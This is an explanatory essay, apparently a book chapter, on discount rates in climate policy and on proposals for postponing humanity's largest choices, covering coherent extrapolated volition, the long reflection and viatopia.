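Climate economists use an explicit objective function, and governments use versions of it to decide how much to spend on cutting emissions. People alive now bear most of the costs, while most of the benefits go to people living decades or centuries later. To compare the two, economists discount future amounts. At a rate of 3% a year, £103 next year is worth the same as £100 today, as *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) explains. The US National Academy of Sciences found that the best climate policy depends as much on the discount rate as on scientific uncertainty about the impacts of warming.

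### The standard objective

Economists usually rank futures by a discounted sum of utility:

W = ∫ e^(−δt) U(Cₜ) dt

Here Cₜ is consumption per person at time t, U(Cₜ) is the wellbeing people get from it, and the integral adds this up over time. The rate of pure time preference, δ, measures how quickly wellbeing counts for less merely because it comes later. If δ is zero, the formula ranks futures with a fixed population just as the undiscounted total view does. If δ is 1.5%, a person's wellbeing in 100 years counts for less than a quarter of the same wellbeing today, and in 500 years for less than 1/1,700.

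Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, describes what this objective omits. Consumption includes clean air and national parks if economists can put a price on them, but the formula gives no weight to animals or to nature for its own sake. It takes population size as given, although climate policy changes how many people are born. It also treats everyone alive at a given time as equally rich, a simplification Greaves considers far from harmless.

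### The Ramsey rule

Policymakers mostly deal with money rather than utility, so they need a discount rate for consumption. The mathematician Frank Ramsey derived the usual formula in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

- **r** is the discount rate on consumption. If society is saving the right amount, it also equals the risk-free return on capital.
- **δ** is the rate of pure time preference.
- **η** measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone twice as rich. If η is 2, it does a quarter as much.
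- **g** is the growth rate of consumption per person.

Suppose δ is 1%, η is 2 and g is 2%. People next year will be 2% richer, so an extra pound will do them about 4% less good. We also discount that good by 1% because it comes later, so a pound next year is worth about 5% less than a pound now. We should save more if investments return more than 5% and less if they return less, so at the best level of saving, the return on capital equals the discount rate.

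The wealth effect, ηg, can also be negative. If climate change makes people 1% poorer each year, with δ at 0.1% and η at 2, the discount rate is −1.9%. A benefit of $1 million in 100 years would then be worth about $6.8 million today, because the people receiving it would need it much more than we do.

### Stern and Nordhaus

The economist Nicholas Stern led a 2006 review for the UK government that called for deep and immediate cuts in emissions. William Nordhaus, whose DICE model is one of the best-known models of the climate and the economy, favoured cuts that start small and grow. The two disagreed about every input to the Ramsey rule.

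| | Stern | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference, δ | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Elasticity, η | 1 | 2 |
| Growth, g | 1.3% | 2% |
| Discount rate, r | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| Value today of $1 million in 100 years | $249,000 | $4,700 |

A policy that costs $100,000 today and produces that benefit is worth much more than it costs at Stern's rate and much less at Nordhaus's. Nordhaus's rate falls if growth slows. With growth of 1.5% and his other inputs unchanged, it is 4.5%, which is the long-run rate that *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) attributes to him. The benefit would then be worth about $12,300.

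Stern thought we should give future people's wellbeing the same weight as our own. He set δ at 0.1% a year only to account for the chance that humanity will no longer exist. That chance adds up to nearly 10% per century. Ramsey had likewise called it "ethically indefensible" to discount wellbeing merely because it comes later.

Disagreement about whether future people matter as much as we do explains only part of the gap, though people often describe the dispute that way. If Nordhaus had adopted Stern's δ and kept his own η and g, his rate would still have been 4.1%, and the benefit would have been worth only $18,000. In *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Nordhaus (2007) objected to the combination of a near-zero δ with a particular utility function, and the arithmetic supports treating the two together.

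Partha Dasgupta showed that in a simple economy where capital always earns 4%, Stern's combination of δ and η implies that people should save 97.5% of their income. Each generation would live in poverty for the sake of richer descendants. Raising η to 2 cuts the savings rate to about 49%. Technological progress lowers it further, since future people will be richer even if we save less. But someone who rejects pure time preference still has to explain why we needn't make enormous sacrifices.

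A high η reflects a concern for equality, although it looks selfish in climate policy because it gives less weight to future benefits. If our descendants will be several times richer than we are, helping them means transferring money from the poor to the rich. The same concern should apply between people alive at the same time. If η is 2, a dollar does 100 times as much good for someone a tenth as rich, so a person who discounts for this reason should also favour large transfers to poor countries.

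Official practice is often inconsistent about this. Broome (2025), in *Philosophy protects the climate*, criticises the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for valuing an American life at 35 times a Bangladeshi one when it estimates the harm from carbon emissions. The EPA bases these values on what people will pay to reduce their risk of death, and poor people pay less because they need the money more. Discounting can make the error worse. A Bangladeshi farmer in 2100 may be poorer than the average American today, but if economists use a single growth rate for the whole world, they discount her losses as though she were richer.

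### Ethical inputs and market rates

In the Ramsey rule, g is a forecast that evidence could confirm or refute, while δ is an ethical judgement if we are asking how much weight future wellbeing deserves. The term η is harder to classify. Economists can estimate it from how people save or avoid risk, but people's choices about their own money don't settle how much society should care about inequality.

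Nordhaus and Martin Weitzman wanted to take the discount rate from financial markets to avoid imposing ethical judgements. Broome replies that relying on market preferences is itself an ethical theory, and a poor one for this purpose. Even if we should follow people's preferences, we should include those of future generations, who don't take part in today's markets.

Nordhaus has a better argument, which Broome's reply doesn't answer. If capital earns 5.5% a year, $50,000 invested today will grow to more than $10 million in a century. If we instead spend the $50,000 on a climate project that gives people $1 million in a century, we leave them worse off than if we had invested the money. This is a good reason to compare climate projects with other investments. But the comparison holds only if somebody makes the investment, nobody spends the proceeds for 100 years, and money can make up for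 a lost coastline or an extinct species.

It is also unclear which market rate to use. Drupp and colleagues report that government bonds around the world returned about 1.8% a year after inflation between 1900 and 2016, and short-term government bills about 0.8%. Returns near 5.5% mostly come from riskier investments and partly compensate investors for the risk. An economist who relies entirely on markets could therefore choose a discount rate close to Stern's.

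In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, Weitzman (2007) was sceptical of Stern's low rate but thought economists were much less sure of the right rate than they claimed. He had argued elsewhere that this uncertainty favours lower rates for the distant future. Suppose there is an even chance that the right rate is 1.4% or 5.5%. Averaging the two present values of our $1 million gives about $127,000, which is equivalent to discounting at a single rate of 2.1%. For a benefit in ten years the equivalent rate is 3.2%, and for one in 300 years it is 1.6%. The equivalent rate falls because the high rate makes distant benefits almost worthless, so nearly all their expected value comes from the possibility that the low rate is right.

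### Sustainability criteria

A path that ends in disaster can have the highest discounted sum of welfare if the disaster comes late enough. Economists who find this unacceptable have proposed other ways of ranking paths.

Under maximin, the best path is the one whose worst-off generation does best. Suppose the present generation has a wellbeing of 10 and could accept 9 to raise every later generation from 10 to 50. Maximin forbids the sacrifice. The economist Geir Asheim criticises leximin for the same reason, saying it may perpetuate poverty. He also objects that undiscounted utilitarianism may require unlimited growth and so produce a very unequal outcome.

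Another proposal is that wellbeing should never decline from one generation to the next. This rule allows the sacrifice only if the generation that makes it receives compensation, because its wellbeing would otherwise fall below the previous generation's. The rule can also forbid improvements. If every generation would otherwise have a wellbeing of 10, a discovery that raises the next generation to 50 and all later ones to 49 breaks the rule, although it makes nobody worse off. The rule is therefore more useful as a warning sign than as an objective.

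Some economists would use such a standard only as a limit. In the "tolerable windows" approach, society first rules out certain outcomes, such as warming above a chosen temperature, and then maximises discounted utility among the paths that remain. The Paris Agreement's temperature targets could serve as such limits. The approach is practical, but we still need to decide where to set the limit and how much to pay to stay within it.

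Rank-discounted utilitarianism discounts generations by how well off they are rather than when they live. It ranks them from worst off to best off and gives each less weight than the one before. If wellbeing always rises, this is the same as ordinary discounting, because later generations are better off. If climate change makes future people poorer than us, they get more weight than we do.

Chichilnisky (1996), in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, starts from two requirements. There must be no dictatorship of the present, meaning that what happens in the distant future must be able to change how two paths compare. There must also be no dictatorship of the future, so the ranking can't depend only on the very long run. Discounted utility violates the first requirement, since its weights shrink so quickly that sufficiently distant generations can never reverse a ranking. Her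 criterion adds a second term that depends only on the long run. For paths that settle at a steady level, a simple version is

W = θ × (discounted average of utility) + (1 − θ) × (long-run level of utility)

where θ is between 0 and 1. Compare a path with utility of 10 for 200 years and nothing afterwards with one at 9 forever. If δ is 2%, the discounted averages are about 9.8 and 9, so discounted utility favours collapse. With θ at 0.9, the first path scores about 8.8 and the second scores 9, so Chichilnisky's criterion favours survival. In Chichilnisky (2009), *Avoiding extinction*, she argues that maximising this kind of objective is equivalent to maximising discounted utility subject to a constraint on long-run survival.

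The criterion protects the very long run but not the time before it. A thousand years of misery starting in 2400 would barely lower the score if wellbeing eventually recovered. The criterion can also encourage endless delay. If one generation must make a sacrifice to secure the long-run level of wellbeing, leaving it to the next generation always raises the discounted average slightly without changing that level. If every generation reasons this way, nobody makes the sacrifice and the long-run level is never secured.

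### Equal treatment over an infinite future

We could try to avoid these difficulties by adding up the wellbeing of all generations with equal weight. But if the future has no end, the totals may be infinite, and other formulas also fail.

The earlier conflict between Pareto and Anonymity in infinite worlds arose from moving infinitely many people at once. One could avoid that conflict by requiring only that a path keeps its value when two generations swap places. Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that even this weaker requirement conflicts with the Pareto principle if the ranking must also be complete and meet a continuity condition like the one in Kaplow and Shavell's theorem. In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra dropped continuity and found that the conflict remains if the objective must assign each path a number.

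Their result holds even if each generation's wellbeing can only be 0 or 1. A proof goes as follows:

1. Match every generation with a different fraction between 0 and 1, so that every fraction is taken. For any cut-off c, let path X(c) give wellbeing 1 to generations whose fraction is below c, and 0 to the rest.
2. Let Y(c) be the same path with one more generation raised from 0 to 1. By the Pareto principle Y(c) scores higher than X(c), so there is a gap between their scores.
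3. Now take a higher cut-off, d. X(d) raises infinitely many generations that X(c) leaves at 0. If necessary, swap the extra generation in Y(c) with one of these, which doesn't change its score. X(d) is then at least as good for every generation and better for some, so it scores higher than Y(c). The gaps for different cut-offs therefore never overlap.
4. Every gap contains a fraction, and we can put all fractions in a numbered list. So we could also list all the gaps. But there is a gap for every cut-off between 0 and 1, and Georg Cantor proved that no list can contain all of those numbers.

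Someone who wants to treat generations equally can instead give up scoring each path with a number. Undiscounted utilitarianism and leximin both have versions for infinite paths, but Asheim notes that these leave some pairs of paths unranked. Alcantud's *The impossibility of social evaluations of infinite streams with strict inequality aversion* finds a similar conflict between numerical objectives and principles that favour reducing inequality, such as the principle that a transfer from a better-off generation to a worse-off one is an improvement.

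These theorems give some support to discounting, but not to any particular rate. If wellbeing has an upper limit, a δ of 0.001% would produce a finite score, as would 1.5%. A constant yearly chance of extinction has the same effect without any bias against later generations, and Stern justified his 0.1% on that basis. If the risk falls quickly enough, as it might for a civilisation spread across many stars, the expected total could be infinite again.

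### What experts recommend

Drupp and colleagues surveyed economists in 2014 about projects with effects more than a century ahead. They identified 627 potential experts from publications in leading journals and used 197 responses. Of these, 181 recommended a discount rate, with a median of 2%, a mean of 2.27% and a range of 0% to 10%.

They also asked which rates each expert would be comfortable recommending. The most widely accepted rate was 2%, which 77% of economists could accept, and 92% could accept some rate between 1% and 3%. Stern's 1.4% was acceptable to 58%, and Nordhaus's 4.5% to 31%.

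The experts agreed much less about δ. Their most common answer was zero, and 38% of them chose 0.1% or less, but the median was 0.5%, the mean 1.1% and the highest answer 8%. Putting each expert's inputs into the Ramsey rule gives a median rate of 3%, and only 36 experts recommended the rate their inputs implied. Many adjusted for things the simple rule omits. Recommended rates were about one percentage point lower among experts who mentioned environmental scarcity, and about 0.7 points lower among those who mentioned uncertainty.

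An extended version of the rule accounts for uncertainty about growth by subtracting ½η(η + 1)σ² from the rate, where σ measures how much growth varies. If η is 2 and σ is 3.6%, this lowers the rate by only about 0.4 percentage points. The whole difference would make sense only if many of the economists think growth is much more volatile than standard estimates suggest, or have other reasons for a lower rate.

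Philosophers gave a similar answer. In *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023) put the same questions to 46 philosophers who had written about discounting. Of the 29 who replied, only 11 recommended a rate, with a median of 2.4% and a mean of 2.27%. All but one of those who gave an acceptable range included 2% in it. An earlier version of the study, *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, reports that 64% of philosophers chose a δ of zero, compared with 25% of economists.

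The philosophers' median η was 1.25, compared with 1 for the economists, so the differences in δ and η partly cancelled out. When Nesje and colleagues put each group's median δ and η into an updated version of DICE, the best policy limited warming to about 1.4°C in 2100 for both groups. The social cost of carbon in 2020, the estimated harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, was $219 using the philosophers' values and $227 using the economists'.

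However, no philosopher in the survey held that median combination of δ and η. If we run the model separately for each expert and then take the median result, the social cost of carbon falls to $112 for philosophers and $130 for economists, and warming reaches 1.8°C. Choosing between two reasonable ways of finding the middle opinion therefore changes the estimated harm by nearly half.

A government that must pick one rate has good reason to consider 2%, because few of these experts would find it unacceptable. The median growth forecast is also useful evidence about growth. But the median δ is a compromise between people who think time has no moral importance and people who think it does, and it gives neither side a reason to change its mind. The surveys also don't show support for discounted utility as an objective. Many philosophers wanted to talk about rights and duties instead, and some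 experts in both surveys thought the public should decide.

The respondents also don't represent the people climate change affects. Of the 183 economists whose location Drupp and colleagues identified, only 14 worked outside Europe and the Americas. Those in Europe recommended an average discount rate of 1.91%, compared with 2.60% for the rest, so the overall average depends partly on where the respondents work.

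### Official rates

Governments have to choose a discount rate even when experts disagree. The 2020 edition of the Green Book, the UK Treasury's guidance on assessing public spending, used the Ramsey rule. Its standard rate of 3.5% was the sum of 1.5%, for time preference and the risk of catastrophe, and 2% growth multiplied by an η of 1. The rate declined for effects more than 30 years away.

The main US guidance on regulations is Circular A-4, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). In 2003 it set discount rates of 3%, based on the return to savers, and 7%, based on the return to private capital. The choice of rate matters a great deal for climate policy. Nesje and colleagues note that the first Trump administration's move from 3% to 7% cut its estimate of the social cost of carbon by a factor of seven. New York State instead moved from 3% to 2%, which raised its estimate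 from $40 to $125 a tonne.

OMB issued a revised circular on 9 November 2023. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell reports that the revision lowered the default discount rate from 3% to 2% and dropped the 7% rate. According to an announcement carried by the American Economic Association, the default fell gradually for distant effects, reaching 1.1% for those between 2164 and 2172, and OMB would update the rates every three years. The revision applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*.

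The revision lasted about a year. In early 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14192 directed OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 circular. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports an objection that the revocation conflicted with the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act, which governs guidance of this kind. At the reinstated rates of 3% and 7%, a benefit of $1 million in 100 years is worth about $52,000 and $1,150 today, compared with about $138,000 at 2%. The 2003 circular recognises that comparisons between generations raise special ethical questions, and it lets agencies also show results at a lower rate.

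A separate document, Circular A-94, covers federal spending programmes. Vought (2025) revoked its 2023 version too, in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, and reinstated the 1992 version, which has a base rate of 7% after inflation. OMB (2026) has since published rates of 3.4% to 4.1% before inflation, based on forecast interest rates on government debt. These rates are for narrower tasks, such as deciding whether to lease or buy a building. OMB's *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026) states that they don't apply to regulations or to cost-benefit analysis of public investment, so agencies can't use them to decide how much a climate rule is worth.

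## Postponing the choice until humanity has reflected

A government has to pick a discount rate this year even if its advisers disagree, but nobody has to decide yet what to do with the galaxies. If people disagree about happiness, suffering and nature partly because they know too little and have not thought about them for long enough, humanity might do better to postpone its largest decisions.

There are three well-known proposals for postponing the choice. With coherent extrapolated volition, an AI system works out what people would want if they had reflected, and acts on that. In a long reflection, people do the thinking themselves before they settle space. A viatopia is a society in a good position to reach an excellent future, whether or not it pauses first.

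| | Extrapolated volition | Long reflection | Viatopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reflects | An AI's model of everyone alive | Perhaps ten billion people, with AI advisers | Left open |
| On what | What humanity would want the AI to do | What is ultimately valuable | People's values and how to act on them |
| For how long | As long as the computation takes | 10,000 to a million years | Possibly only a few years |
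| What has to wait | Anything on which people's wishes conflict | Space settlement and other irreversible steps | Steps that rule out many futures |
| What makes the result binding | The AI's power | Left open | Stable institutions, not yet specified |

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed setting the goal of an AI far more capable than any human by having it predict what humanity would want under better conditions. He thought that giving it a list of moral principles instead would leave out most of what people care about and make the programmers' mistakes permanent.

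He starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what he wants in this sense his volition. To find the volition of humankind, the AI models people's minds and works out how their wishes would change:

- **Fuller knowledge.** The AI corrects factual mistakes, such as Fred's about the boxes.
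- **Longer thought.** It predicts what people would conclude if they had more time and could think better.
- **Becoming who we wish to be.** Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to grow out of it. The AI ignores his decision, because a less hateful Fred would be horrified by it.
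- **Growth together.** People's views depend on the company they keep, so the AI predicts how they would influence one another over the years.
- **Action only where wishes cohere.** The AI acts on a wish if many people would clearly share it and few would strongly oppose it.

Coherence depends on how strong and settled people's preferences are, as well as on how many people hold them, so a strong, settled preference held by 10% of people could cancel out a weak and confused one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that would be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

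Yudkowsky meant all this as a starting point. People's extrapolated wishes could replace the whole procedure with something else, such as a constitution, or direct voting once people were wise enough for it. He guessed that people would want emergency help and a few simple background rules, not an AI that planned their lives. While finishing the paper, he decided that even his rules about agreement should be easy to replace. Otherwise, people who wanted a better rule than compromise would first have to compromise to adopt it.

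The result binds everyone because the AI is powerful enough to carry it out. The programmers may switch the AI off before it becomes unstoppable, but they may not steer it. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it. But he was sure that something in even a very good future would horrify us, much as most American abolitionists in 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. The judge would block moral progress if she rejected whatever shocked her, but she would be no safeguard if she accepted it regardless.

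### Whose wishes count

Yudkowsky would extrapolate the wishes of everyone alive and give the programmers no extra say. He imagines that members of al-Qaeda are building such an AI and are careful enough to worry about their own mistakes. They ask what advice they would give to an atheist with the same job. Telling him to obey the Qur'an would be pointless, because he would refuse. The best advice he might accept is to extrapolate the wishes of all humanity, so they should follow it too.

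Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, explains why it leaves out animals and the dead. If living people would want to include them after reflecting, the AI can do so later, whereas including them from the start might be an irreversible mistake. Arbital acknowledges that the programmers could use the same argument to extrapolate only themselves, so it also relies on the idea that everyone alive is the obvious group to agree on, since living people can object if the AI ignores them.

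A commenter on the page replies that there is no obvious group to choose. One could weight people by their present influence, or count everyone who has ever lived, or count future generations. If the aim is to stop people fighting over the AI, equal weights are an odd choice, because they take influence away from the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. This is a good objection to treating equal weights as neutral. One can still defend them as fair, but then the programmers have written in a moral principle. Future people and animals would also count only as far as living people would care about them.

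Even after reflection, most people might not care enough to stop anyone with enough computing power from creating conscious beings and torturing them. Yudkowsky thought this was possible but refused to forbid it in advance, because programmers who adjust the procedure until it gives the right answer might as well dictate the answer.

Arbital adds a check by the people who contributed to the project. After extrapolating everyone, the AI extrapolates only these contributors, who can accept or reject the first result but not edit it. If they reject it, the AI tries again, leaving out any part of a person's reasoning that would ignore other people's welfare if it had the power to. If they reject that result too, the AI shuts down. This might prevent some horrors, but it gives the contributors two vetoes that nobody else has.

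### When wishes do not cohere

The result may depend on how the AI idealises people. It needs a definition of wisdom before it can work out what wiser versions of them would think, so it has to start from their present opinions about what wisdom is and refine those. Yudkowsky accepts that different starting definitions might lead to different final answers, each correct by its own standards. He also worries that the conclusions could be too distant from what people think now. People would accept some conclusions as soon as someone explained them, and others only after years of education. The most distant would mean nothing to them, and it is hard to see why such conclusions should bind them.

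Yudkowsky expected a good deal of agreement because many disputes depend on factual mistakes, and hatreds tend to cancel out, since each side hates the other, while people who love everyone want compatible things. Where wishes still conflict, the AI would not act. For example, Arbital suggests that nearly everyone would want protection from a murderous AI, but people might never agree about pizza toppings. If wishes conflicted on everything, the AI would shut down and the programmers could try another definition. Yudkowsky would allow them about three attempts, since anyone who tried sixteen would in effect be picking the answer.

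An AI can stay out of people's choice of pizza because each person can have a different one. But a total utilitarian who wants to fill a galaxy with people and an environmentalist who wants to leave it untouched can't both get what they want, and if the AI does nothing, whoever reaches the galaxy first will decide.

There are also severe technical difficulties. Nobody knows how to extrapolate one person's wishes, let alone eight billion people's, and a sufficiently detailed model of a person might be conscious. According to Arbital, the task is far too hard for the first advanced AI.

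### The long reflection

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord divides humanity's future into three stages. Humanity first makes existential risk low and keeps it low, then reflects on what it wants, and only then fulfils its potential. He calls the middle stage the long reflection.

*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which MacAskill describes the same idea. He imagines perhaps ten billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable, and elsewhere suggests a million years. AI systems would supply arguments, and perhaps new kinds of moral experience, but people would make the judgements, at least at first. MacAskill thought it would be reckless to tell an AI to work out what is right and then do it. During the reflection, nobody would settle other stars or build civilisation around a single ideal. Ord would also postpone redesigning human biology.

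MacAskill argues for postponing the choice mainly because thoughtful people have made terrible moral mistakes. Aristotle was brilliant and committed to ethics, yet he defended slavery as necessary for some people to live well. The essay *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that people settling space a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery with them, sixty years ago segregation, and today factory farming. MacAskill compares the long reflection to thinking before you choose a career. Spending ten thousand years out of a billion on it would be like spending seven hours of an eighty-year life.

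He left open how to organise the debate and how its conclusions would bind anyone. He hoped that people with different values would find a goal they could all support. If they could not settle some questions, they might compromise by giving part of the universe to art and ordinary flourishing and other parts to pure bliss.

Postponing the choice seems to give even pessimists a reason to prevent extinction. Someone who suspects that suffering matters far more than happiness might want humanity to survive so that our descendants can reflect and, if she is right, decide not to settle space. Lukas Gloor, in an essay that MichaelA quotes, thinks people rely on this argument too much. If careful and compassionate people control the future, they will avoid most of the terrible outcomes anyway. He worries more about futures in which such people never gain control, and preventing extinction makes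 those futures possible too. Gloor accepts that the chance to reflect has some value, because our descendants will know more than we do. But his objection is strong for anyone who expects most future suffering to come from accidents and conflict.

### Viatopia

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a more general idea. His essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, January 2026) describes a viatopia as a stopping place on the way to a near-best future. People can aim for it before they know what that future looks like, just as a lost traveller can sensibly climb to higher ground before she knows which way to go.

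*What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill 2026), a version of the essay with notes, defines a viatopia more precisely as a society with at least half the expected value of a guaranteed best feasible future. On MacAskill's scale, where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1, that means at least 0.5. His earlier estimates put our own prospects at around 0.08. A common-sense utopia would not qualify if it were worth only 0.1 and would never change, but a poorer society would qualify if it were likely to become something much better.

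Rawls used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health, wealth and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests there are also "societal primary goods", which help a society whatever future its members are aiming for. His examples are material abundance, scientific and technological ability, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, the ability to gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds that a society would be more likely to choose well if it kept many futures possible, encouraged people to reflect on their values, helped better arguments win, and made these arrangements hard to overturn.

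Some people will want only some of these goods, or will want them in a particular order. For example, someone who fears that humanity will spread suffering through the galaxy may not want it to have better technology until it has better values.

MacAskill contrasts his approach with two others. Utopians decide what an ideal society looks like and try to build it. He thinks their record is bad even apart from the atrocities, because most utopias since Plato's *Republic* look awful to later readers. Karl Popper favoured "piecemeal engineering", in which people solve the most urgent problems one at a time without a grand plan. MacAskill compares this to always walking uphill, which may leave you on top of a small hill rather than the highest one. He thinks it would be a poor guide to the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans, because many huge problems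 would come at once. People would have to choose between speeding AI up to cure diseases and slowing it down to become wiser and safer.

One commenter asked when the two approaches would lead to different decisions, since piecemeal reformers also want wealth and safety. Property claims in space are a possible example. They harm hardly anyone today, so a reformer who deals with urgent problems has no reason to act, but early claims might determine who owns the galaxy. Popper's approach has the advantage that we can usually tell whether a reform has worked, which is much easier than telling whether a society is on track for a destination that nobody has identified.

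David Mathers, another commenter, asks why we should be any better at describing a viatopia than a utopia. The traveller knows she will see further from higher ground, but we know much less about which institutions help good arguments win. Wei Dai points out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are good. Mathers also notes that the essay never mentions concentrated power. A rich, safe and scientifically advanced dictatorship could have most of the societal primary goods.

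One reader suggested that competitive markets, with taxes on harm to third parties, might be enough. Ord replied that efficient markets guarantee only that nobody could gain without somebody else losing, which could still leave billions of people in poverty. The reader agreed that the plan would have to include redistribution, which brings back the question of how much to redistribute and to whom.

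### Past moral progress as evidence

Postponing a decision helps most if people who reflect end up agreeing. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought asks whether most people with power would come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and also want to act on it. Both conditions matter, because people could converge on a mistaken view, or agree on the correct one and not act on it.

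History seems encouraging. Attitudes to slavery, women and civil rights have improved, and most dictatorships now pretend to be democracies. According to the World Values Survey, societies tend to become more secular and to care more about self-expression as they grow richer and move from industry to knowledge work.

Forethought thinks the apparent improvement in values so far is weak evidence about the future. Modern values shaped our own, so we would probably think that values had improved whichever way they had moved. The spread of liberal values may have been partly luck, and values might be far more authoritarian today if Germany had won the Second World War. Liberal societies may also have done well because their values suited an industrial economy, in which case the trend could end once machines do all the work.

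People also won many of these improvements by demanding them. Chickens can't demand better treatment, and humans kill about 200 million of them a day. Engineers might design digital minds that never complain about servitude, and people who never come into existence can't complain at all. A total utilitarian might even think the world has become worse in some ways, such as through falling fertility. Forethought suggests that the US would now have more than a billion people if its fertility rate had never fallen below four.

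These are good reasons not to expect progress to continue by itself. They are weaker evidence about what would happen if billions of well-informed people spent centuries on moral questions, because nobody has ever tried that.

### Moral truth and motivation

According to moral realism, some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If so, people who reflect well could converge on those truths. But Forethought expects the truth to strike most people as strange, and doubts that they would act on it. If moral beliefs don't always motivate us, we may decide that we ought to give far more to charity and still not do it. If they do always motivate us, we have a reason to avoid learning inconvenient moral truths, which may be why people dislike lectures about charity.

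Most people want particular things rather than whatever turns out to be best. You might suspect that after countless years of reflection you would see no justification for putting your partner before a stranger, but you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present. Superintelligent advisers might not change what people want, because people can choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do. Greater wealth might not change it either. At a 5% return, the world's billionaires earn about $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that amount.

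If moral realism is false, morality may be closer to what people already want, but people no longer share a common target. An antirealist could say that the best future for you to promote is the one you would prefer after ideal reflection. Forethought replies that, in that case, there is no single correct way to reflect. People can disagree about how far to trust their intuitions, which arguments should persuade them, and how much they are willing to change. Their theories also contain free parameters, such as how much happiness a piece of knowledge is worth. An AI that extrapolated everyone's volition would have to make all these choices for them.

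The argument is a convincing case against expecting complete agreement. But rough agreement would be enough unless, as Forethought believes, only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best.

The result of a long reflection might be evidence about moral realism. In one of the interviews that MichaelA collected, MacAskill says that if well-informed people reflected for a very long time and still disagreed, he would be more doubtful that there is a correct answer. Agreement would be harder to interpret, because people who had lived together for ten thousand years might agree through conformity as well as insight.

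The pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, concludes that humans should leave most of the important decisions to AI systems built to care about finding the moral truth and to act on what they find. If there is no such truth, the systems would follow a compromise between the views that people would reach after reflecting. Humans should first test whether the systems are honest, coherent, good at philosophy and willing to change their minds. Humans might keep control of nearby resources.

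This could solve the problem of motivation, but only if developers want to build such systems and the public agrees to obey them. It would also be hard to check the systems' moral judgement. Bentham's Bulldog suggests surveying professional philosophers, but they disagree about most of the questions we would want the systems to answer.

### Enforcement and world government

The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2021 that a long reflection would require a very intrusive world government. Many small choices add up to changes that are too expensive to reverse, as when millions of people buy cars and cities grow to suit them. Preventing all such changes for centuries would mean controlling ordinary life, whereas preventing a nuclear war means controlling a few weapons. Hanson also expected people to get used to a static world and come to admire it. A small group could keep the reflection going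 forever if ending it required a strong consensus.

Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, raises similar doubts. He expects that only authoritarian institutions could keep people from pursuing their own interests for so long. He also wonders why people who had managed 10,000 years of shared philosophy would want to stop.

Defenders reply that they do not mean this. According to *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord did not intend the idea as an exact plan. In *The Precipice*, he hopes humanity can achieve security with only the international rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. A society could also allow changes that would be hard to reverse and forbid only irreversible ones, such as launching self-copying probes towards other galaxies.

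This is a good answer to Hanson's point about ordinary life, but everyone would still have to obey the rule for thousands of years, since a single successful launch would break it. Some of the forbidden steps would also be very tempting. For example, a society that funds research on Alzheimer's disease would struggle to tell its citizens that they can't live past 120 until philosophers reach a conclusion.

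### Stagnation and moral learning

A pause might also make people worse at thinking about morality. Engineers and traders who misunderstand the world soon find out, and their habits of careful thought may benefit everyone else. Without that correction, ideas could spread because they are pleasant to believe or show loyalty to a group. If the economy stopped growing, people could become richer only at one another's expense, which would give them a strong incentive to use moral arguments against each other. In his reply to MacAskill, Wei Dai says that morality is already largely a contest for status, and that people rarely admit this because doing so lowers their status.

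However, success in competition is not a sign of moral insight. Slave-owning empires won many wars. MacAskill mentions a gentler test, which resembles Nozick's idea of a "meta-utopia". Different communities try to build different ideal societies, people can leave any of them, and the best ones win over time because people choose to live there. This seems better than war, but migrants choose what suits them, and a society may suit them because it exploits animals or digital minds that can't leave.

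A viatopia avoids much of this problem because it need not halt change. Its members could trade, invent things and try new ways of living while they reflected. The reflection might also be short. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that AI could eventually make more progress in a few years than humans could in a thousand. AI may speed up arguments that much, but some moral learning depends on experience. If a community raises its children in a new way, it will need about twenty years to see how they turn out, however fast anyone can think.

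Viatopia also needs enforcement. Its members have to keep many futures possible while making its institutions hard to overturn. Anyone whose ideal future requires different institutions will feel that the members have already ruled out an important option.

### The cost of delay

If the resources in space will last for a billion years, as Bostrom assumes, waiting 10,000 years wastes only 0.001% of them, and waiting a million years wastes 0.1%. A total utilitarian should therefore accept even the million-year delay if it makes the future more than about 0.1% better in expectation, though people alive now have less reason to wait that long.

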